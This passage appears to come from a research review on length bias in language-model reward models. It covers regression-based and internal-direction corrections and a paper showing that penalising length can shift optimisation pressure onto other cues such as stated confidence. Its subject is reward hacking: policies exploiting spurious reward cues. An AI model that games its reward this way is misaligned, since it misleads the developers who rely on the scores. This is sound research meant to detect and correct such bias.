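They estimate b by local regression. For any given length, they fit a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and use it to find the expected score. They subtract this from an answer's actual score to get its calibrated score. For example, suppose answers of 300 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of 1,500 characters score 2.2. A 300-character answer that scores 1.6 has a calibrated score of 0.6, and a 1,500-character answer that scores 2.5 has a calibrated score of 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

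Huang and colleagues applied this to 33 reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.02 to +9.22. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 2.18 points, and applying the regression method to headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised it by 1.86. The correction reversed more verdicts for reward models whose scores depended more strongly on length.

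The success of such a simple subtraction suggests that many of these reward models had learned something about quality that their preference for length obscured. If length had completely displaced quality during training, as the simple feature did in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, subtracting its effect would have left little but noise. The result is consistent with length being an easily extracted cue that adds its own bonus to the score, but it doesn't show where that bonus came from.

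The gain from subtracting the estimated effect of length also doesn't show that the reward models' bonus for length was excessive for the data they learned from. A perfect learner could gain from the same subtraction if long answers were better in its training data but not in RewardBench. RewardBench may in fact favour short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Huang and colleagues got their best result there by subtracting about 1.4 times the estimated effect, which penalises length rather than just removing the bonus.

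Agreement with human votes is better evidence. Huang and colleagues used the reward model FsfairX to rank language models by their answers, then compared that ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Correcting the reward model's scores for length raised the rank correlation from 0.906 to 0.951. Arena voters somewhat favour long answers too, so the correction would probably help only if FsfairX gave length more weight than the voters did.

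The method's weak point is its assumption that longer answers are no better on average. Where they are better, the regression treats part of their quality as bias. The regression also pools answers to different prompts, so it can correct for a link between reward and length that doesn't exist among answers to the same prompt.

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested a length correction on five reward models, four of them recent, using 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all four recent models ended up favouring shorter answers. On maths questions, all five models ended up favouring longer answers. When one of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked the best of 64 maths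 answers, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A correction that helped the reward models of 2024 can therefore add a length bias to newer models that had little of it before.

### Removing a direction inside the model

*One Bias After Another* makes a similar subtraction inside the reward model. The researchers averaged its internal states for wordy correct answers and for concise correct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from the internal state h of every new answer before the model computed a score:

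h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length 1, and p · h measures how far h points along p. Removing that component from h narrowed the gap between wordy and concise correct answers on maths questions, for DeBERTa, which had favoured wordy answers, and for newer models that had penalised them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging.

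The researchers could not use a fixed adjustment to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. To separate the two, a judge has to know whether the user is right, and no fixed adjustment for agreement provides that information.

This contrast supports the idea that length is an easily extracted cue, since a single direction captures much of its effect on the score. But a feature can be easy to extract and still have the right weight, so the result better explains why length is easy to remove than why reward models overweight it.

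### When another cue takes over

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for one cue can make a policy exploit another, because cues are correlated in the policy's answers. For example, hedging adds words, so confident answers may tend to be shorter. A reward for length then discourages confidence, and removing that reward lets confidence rise.

A small calculation shows how. Let length and stated confidence be normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, with standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, and let the reward give them weights w_L and w_C. Optimisation at strength β then shifts their averages by

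shift in length = β(w_L + ρw_C)

shift in confidence = β(w_C + ρw_L)

The next table uses invented values: β = 5, ρ = −0.5, w_L = 0.3 and w_C = 0.2.

| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| Weight on length removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The policy becomes four times as prone to drift towards confidence, although the judge's weight on confidence hasn't changed. If the two cues were uncorrelated in the starting policy, confidence would shift by 1.0 both before and after the correction.

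The outcome therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. The paper proves this more generally by constructing four starting policies for which the same correction to the same reward model leads to four outcomes: success, success with some drift in another cue, substitution and overcorrection. Every score computed on a fixed set of test answers is identical in all four cases, even if the test includes the true reward. Telling the cases apart requires measuring several cues in the answers that policies write before and after the correction. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the paper was reported with enough measurements to do this.

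In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using as its reward the score from a recent Skywork reward model minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty size and tested them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with open answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
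|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% | 62% |

Answers became shorter, slightly more confident and much less often correct on TriviaQA. The penalty probably caused these changes, because the policies trained without it were about as accurate and confident as the original Llama. Sycophancy showed no consistent change.

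It is less clear that pressure moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers was responsible. There was also little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens, and *One Bias After Another* found that this reward model already penalised wordy correct answers. The length penalty mostly added a new preference for short answers, so the damage could be ordinary overcorrection.

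The paper suggests testing for one kind of overcorrection by subtracting only part of a cue's estimated effect and seeing whether the policy improves. If some smaller correction helps, the full one was too large, but if none does, the cue was carrying useful information. The researchers did not run this test on their own penalty or on Huang and colleagues' method.

### Which causes fit these results

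The corrections best fit the explanation that length is easy to extract and that the training data did too little to separate it from quality. That would explain why a modest number of counterexamples weakens the preference for length, and why subtracting length's estimated effect from the reward can improve accuracy. The corrections are evidence against the idea that length usually stops a reward model from learning anything about quality. They also suggest that some of the reliance on length was a reasonable response to poor information, since even a perfect learner would rely on length to some extent given the same data.

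Attempted corrections don't show whether the cause is the labels, pretraining or memorised exceptions. Any of these could give a reward model the same unwanted bonus for length, and new training pairs or a subtraction for length would shrink that bonus whatever its origin. Balancing the labels comes closest to testing one cause, because it removes their imbalance and leaves the base model unchanged. But in some of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the link between length and score remained after balancing. In those datasets, either something other than the imbalance was responsible or the longer answers were better.
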